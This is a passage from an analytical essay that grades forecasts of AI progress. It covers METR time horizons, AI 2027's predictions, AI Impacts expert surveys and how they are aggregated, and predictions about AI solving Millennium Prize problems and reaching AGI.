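Doubling times were much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles all the horizons but doesn't change their growth rate. Forecasters would therefore do better to predict the growth rate, which can be checked even after METR changes its tasks, as long as it tests some of the same models on the old and new tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR hired stronger workers for harder tasks, which would bias the growth rate too.

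Cotra also doubts that very long horizons mean much. Debugging one failing test takes an hour and is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project is often a collection of shorter jobs that they could do at once, just as a maths test with 100 questions is 100 tasks of 30 seconds. If so, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by dividing them up. A colleague of hers suggested instead measuring the calendar time that a large team would need. A forecast that the horizon will reach 1,000 hours may be difficult to score because there is no agreed definition of a 1,000-hour task.

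### Forecasts that were too high

The AI 2027 scenario is the best-known forecast that overestimated the pace of progress. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a detailed story of how AI might develop up to the arrival of superintelligence, with many checkable numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the scenario, compared it with events through the end of 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated a pace for each prediction, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

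Overall, they estimated that progress was about 0.65 times as fast as the scenario predicted, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 0.75. The estimate depends on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 0.75 in February. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that a company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, a valuation OpenAI reached in October. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

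The accuracy of the time horizon forecast depends on which version is used. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the team's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the team's published graph, which contained an error.

At 75% of the predicted pace, something expected in 12 months takes 16. This error is much smaller than the panel's on FrontierMath, where models passed the 2030 forecast more than four years early. AI 2027 also described the outcome its writers considered most likely, which Todd points out comes earlier than their median. When a few possible futures are very slow, the median date falls later than the most likely one, so events can lag behind the scenario even if its writers weren't too optimistic on average. The gap has also been closing. Mowshowitz considers the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic to be several months ahead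 of the scenario.

Metaculus forecasters had a more mixed record in a tournament that the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of machine learning papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance. Prieto found no evidence of overall bias in either direction across the 69 questions.

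Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but not the number of new papers or computing power, which suggests they weren't simply too cautious about AI. The difference fits the idea that progress is especially fast where a computer can check the answer and labs are competing for the record. But some of the other measures were poor guides to AI. One tracked the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers over six months depends partly on conference deadlines.

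The forecasters were also not very accurate, despite the prize money. About 70% of their final forecasts beat a forecast that treated every value in the range as equally likely, but their average score was well below the site's usual level. When they were too optimistic, they tended to be badly wrong. The true value was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between the 10th and 50th.

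Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 show a similar split between kinds of task. In January, she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave the easier ones about an 80% chance of being completed by the end of the year and the harder ones about 20%. When she reviewed them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), models had clearly finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. They had also proved enough new theorems that her harder maths task, writing a paper for a top journal, seemed to her "beaten in spirit", although people doubted that AI could write the paper itself. Models were still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

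She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She had given five of the ten milestones an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and the other five a 20% chance, so about five should happen if her probabilities were right. By mid-August, two clearly had and two more were arguable. That is compatible with good calibration, and the tasks where she was most clearly too cautious were in maths.

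## When will a milestone be reached?

Cotra's ten milestones for 2026 all had a deadline within the year. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers to predict much more distant milestones, up to machines being able to do every human job. Most of the predicted dates are still in the future, but a few forecasts can be checked because AI has already reached the milestones. The forecasts for mathematics were almost three decades too late.

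### Who answers the surveys

AI Impacts has run the survey four times, and the table covers the first three. The last two columns give the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | People invited | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
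| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | Half the authors at the same two conferences, chosen at random | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The fourth survey ran in December 2024 and had 1,580 respondents, but its report came out only in 2026.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues first tried the survey on two small groups and offered $50 to only one. That group responded much more often, so they offered the money to everyone. They estimate that the median respondent took 16 minutes to complete the whole survey, which also covered the risks and social effects of AI, leaving little time to think about any one date.

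A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed out that its low response rate could have biased its results. The most relevant gap for forecasts of dates may be that people in industry, who are more likely to know about unpublished progress, were only 61% as common among respondents as among those who didn't reply. People with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond. But among respondents, neither citations nor years in the field made a significant difference to the date they gave for machines doing every task, so a more complete sample might not have given very different answers.

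### Turning three answers into one curve

Each respondent in 2023 forecast four of the 39 tasks, chosen at random, so the date for each task comes from about 250 people. To fit a gamma curve F to a person's three pairs of a time *t* and a probability *p*, Grace and colleagues made this sum as small as possible:

Σ (p − F(t))²

Averaging everyone's curves gives the chance that respondents as a group assign to each year:

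group curve(t) = (1/N) × Σ F(t)

The headline date is the year in which this group curve reaches 50%. It can be decades away from the median respondent's own date. Suppose three people think the chance of some milestone by 2047 is 5%, 20% and 95%. The average is 40%, but the median is 20%.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers using the median and combining the questions about tasks and occupations. This gave a 50% date of 2073, compared with the 2047 that Grace and colleagues found for tasks. Adamczewski had little confidence that the median was better than the mean, so 2073 is a reasonable alternative estimate rather than a correction.

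The fitted curves distort some answers too. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Still, replacing the gamma curves with more flexible ones barely changed the group's dates.

Grace and colleagues discarded incoherent answers from 206 people in 2023 who gave a milestone a lower probability of being reached by a later date than by an earlier one. Any milestone that AI reaches by 2033 has also been reached by 2043, so the probability cannot fall. The researchers counted answers of "never" as 100 million years.

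### Asking for a year or a probability

The table shows the median answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them, before any curve fitting. The first three columns of answers come from respondents who gave years, and the last three from respondents who gave probabilities.

| Milestone | Years until a 10% chance | Years until a 50% chance | Years until a 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 40 or 50 years |
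|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| Every occupation | 40 | 70 | 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

People who named a year put the 50% chance of machines that can do every task 20 years away. People who named a probability gave only a 30% chance within 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. After curve fitting, the two estimates were 17 and 34 years. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally.

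The gap between tasks and occupations is larger and harder to defend. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents put the date for occupations 69 years after the date for tasks. Before giving their date, those asked about occupations forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back. Some may also have had in mind when employers would replace people, though they were asked to consider only what was feasible.

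Grace and colleagues also tried a third approach, asking people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At that rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for every task, and far from the 93 years for every occupation.

### A forecast that jumped 13 years

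The year by which machine learning researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in 2019, including 49 whose answers could be matched to earlier ones, and the group's date was 2060. It was 2060 again in the 2022 survey. Over the next 14 months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, it moved to 2047.

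The larger sample in 2023 doesn't explain the jump, because people from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. The respondents probably did change their minds. But their dates for individual tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved later. It is strange that the date for the final milestone moved 13 years earlier while the dates for most of the tasks leading to it hardly changed.

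It is sensible to change a forecast after surprising news, and people who study the subject full time do it too. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. By November, after METR had published its study of Anthropic, the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) all expected one to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress.

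One piece of evidence prompted that change, whereas in the AI Impacts surveys, asking for a probability instead of a year moves the predicted date by 17 years with no new evidence. This is more than the shift that attracted much attention in 2023.

### Essays, laundry and StarCraft

Whether a forecast was right depends on the exact wording of the milestone. The respondents in 2016 expected that by 2026 AI would write a high-school history essay good enough to earn a high grade and get past plagiarism detectors. GPT-4 met that description in 2023, when it got the top grade on an American Advanced Placement history exam that includes essays. The forecast was three years too late, a moderate error for a milestone reached after seven years.

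Respondents to the 2016 survey expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing shop employee by around 2022. No robot could do so then, and the 2023 survey still listed the task. Their forecasts for several other tasks also look too early. Grace and colleagues compared newer forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and 15 had later dates in the newer surveys.

Strict wording can also mean that an apparent success doesn't count. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to match the best players of the video game StarCraft II by about 2022. In 2019 Google DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, but it received data directly from the game's software, while the milestone requires a system that has only a video of the screen. AlphaStar also wasn't better than the best humans.

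AI Impacts kept all the 2016 tasks in later surveys, including any that AI might already have done. A gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so it always reaches 50% at a later date. A future date for the history essay in the 2023 results is therefore weak evidence of what respondents thought AI could do at the time.

### Mathematics

The 2023 respondents considered solving a famous open problem in mathematics the hardest of the 39 tasks. Grace and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that respondents expected AI to do this by 2050, and to prove theorems good enough for a top journal by 2045. In the December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the date for a famous problem was about 2054, roughly four years later, although Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July.

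Other forecasters expected it sooner, but still not soon enough. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved one. Experts who gave high probabilities often pointed to AI's Olympiad gold medals and its rising FrontierMath scores. Those who gave low probabilities replied that an Olympiad problem takes a gifted teenager an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take whole careers. One cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems.

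Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because he thought solving problems with known answers might be much easier than having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, formerly the head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such rapid progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, that he had found with the company's Claude model. Computers have checked both proofs. But the conditions in the forecasts were different.

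| Forecasters | What AI had to do | Forecast | Met by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published researchers, 2024 | Solve a long-standing open problem without further human input | 50% by about 2054 | Very probably |
| Expert panel, 2025 | Solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to | 60% by 2040 | Yes |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | Solve a Millennium problem independently and have the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal | 50% by December 2035 | Not until a journal publishes one |

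The Riemann hypothesis proof clearly meets the panel's condition, but not the one in the AI Impacts survey. Alpöge guided the work until near the end, which counts as human input. The Navier–Stokes proof is a better candidate for the survey's condition, since about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

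The least famous results may be the best evidence that AI has met the milestone as strictly worded. The survey describes an AI that receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems and solves one. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds more open problems by October, and Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. If even one of those the model solved counts as long-standing, it met the condition, regardless of who deserves credit for Navier–Stokes.

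The forecast also looks slightly worse under the AI Impacts definition of a feasible task, which allows a lab up to a year to succeed. By that definition, a task that AI did in September 2026 was arguably feasible by late 2025, less than a year after the survey that put it in 2054.

The stricter theorem milestone requires AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself. Most of the recent successes were on questions that people had already asked, so they don't show whether AI has reached the milestone.

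The 17 forecasters on the Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035 and gave a 26.5% chance of success before 2030. A journal can take years to review a long proof, so the question could stay open long after AI has done the mathematics. A forecaster could therefore predict the date of the proof correctly and still be wrong about when the question resolves.

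The respondents also got the order of events wrong. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous problem. It is hard to say whether AI can write a novel good enough for the bestseller list, since sales depend on much besides the writing. Respondents expected the famous problem to be the last of the 39 tasks AI would achieve, but AI solved one before anyone had shown that robots could wire a house from a one-sentence request, which respondents had expected ten years before the famous problem.

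### When will there be artificial general intelligence?

The expert panel has also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. For its April–May 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost at most five times as much as human labour.

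The headline median date of 2050, or 2047 for superforecasters, is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median probability of that happening was 80%. Assuming it happens, they gave a 25% chance that the date would fall by 2039 and a 75% chance that it would fall by 2065.

Multiplying the two answers gives the overall chance that the event happens by a given year. If the event has an 80% chance of ever happening, and a 50% chance of happening by 2050 if it happens at all, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Interpolating between the experts' dates for 50% and 75% puts this at about 2057. The date is only approximate because it combines medians from two separate questions.

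Both dates are later than 2047, the year published researchers gave in 2023 for when machines would do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The panel's milestone should be easier, because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. The panel also answered two and a half years later, after much progress. Differences between the groups or between the questions could explain some of the gap.

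Asking what its panel will agree on lets the Forecasting Research Institute score forecasts about events that are hard to define, but it can also confuse readers. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post about the panel, points out that the institute's report had presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would say that the world looked most like the rapid scenario, and their average answer was 23%. An expert could answer 23% because they are certain that 23% of the panel will say so, or because they see a 23% chance that the whole panel will say so and a 77% chance that nobody will. Only the second expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance of being the majority view. The institute has since corrected the wording.

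### Pioneers and lab leaders

Some of the field's founders made the opposite mistake and expected milestones too soon. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had built some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, although people had come up with the conjecture. Both forecasts were about 30 years early, and published researchers' forecasts about mathematics were too late by roughly as much.

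Simon also predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Neither forecast included a probability, so they can't be given a Brier score. They are also poor evidence of what the typical researcher of the time believed, because people remember them for being wrong.

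By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). That deadline hasn't passed, but some shorter ones have. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026. Only one of them, that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, had come true.

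The four failures make the lab leaders look worse than they should. In one, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning but not a lab leader, predicted that AI would soon replace the work of radiologists. In another, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025, which is hard to mark as simply right or wrong. The site also looks for the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are likely to be the riskiest.

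Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which did not happen. In a securities filing of October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The prediction came true at one company about a year late, but Amodei had been talking about code in general.

That fits Todd's rule of thumb that whatever a lab leader expects in six months will take between six and 18 months. By this standard, the leaders were the most accurate group of the past 18 months, even though they are usually raising money, which gives them a reason to sound optimistic. But predictions about the next year have not had time to be wrong by decades. If AGI takes until 2050, the leaders' five-year forecasts will have been about 20 years too early.

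### What a median can be blamed for

A 50% date of 2054 does not mean that researchers expected nothing to happen before 2054. They gave even odds that it would happen sooner, so the fair question is how much probability they gave to 2026. If the chance of success is the same every year, the chance of success within *t* years is

1 − 0.5^(t / m)

where *m* is the number of years until the 50% date. For the maths problem, *m* is 30 and *t* is 2, which gives 4.5%. The formula is a rough guide, but it works well on a forecast for which Grace and colleagues report two points. In 2023, respondents put the 50% date for machines doing every task 24 years away. The formula then implies an 11% chance by 2027, and the group's own figure was 10%.

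An event with a probability of 4.5% should happen about one time in 22. The survey covered 39 tasks, so one such surprise would be unremarkable if the other forecasts had held up and the outcomes were unrelated. The same general improvement in language models drives progress on many of the tasks, so a few milestones reached early are also weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem.

The long deadline also hides errors in the other direction. The panel's forecast of 60% by 2040 would get a Brier score of 0.16 now that the event has happened, which is better than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. It would get the same score if AI had solved its first Millennium problem in 2039. Todd's forecast of 7% by the end of 2027 scores 0.86 because it was for a nearer date.

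A single date also hides how much the researchers disagreed. In Adamczewski's analysis, the middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance that machines would be able to do every task or occupation by 2048. Summarizing this as "experts expect it in 2073" suggests a confidence that the researchers as a group did not express.

The respondents are responsible for some of the problems, however. They predicted that every occupation would be automated 69 years after every task, and they expected a famous maths problem to be solved after everything else on the list had been achieved. The people who answered in December 2024 had seen AI reach a silver medal at the Olympiad, yet the group's predicted date for solving a famous maths problem moved later.

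Some of the researchers who expected early success in mathematics may have been right. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised 2023 survey answers, so anyone can check those researchers' other forecasts. But each person forecast only four of the 39 tasks, which is too few to distinguish someone who understood where AI was going from someone who made a lucky guess.
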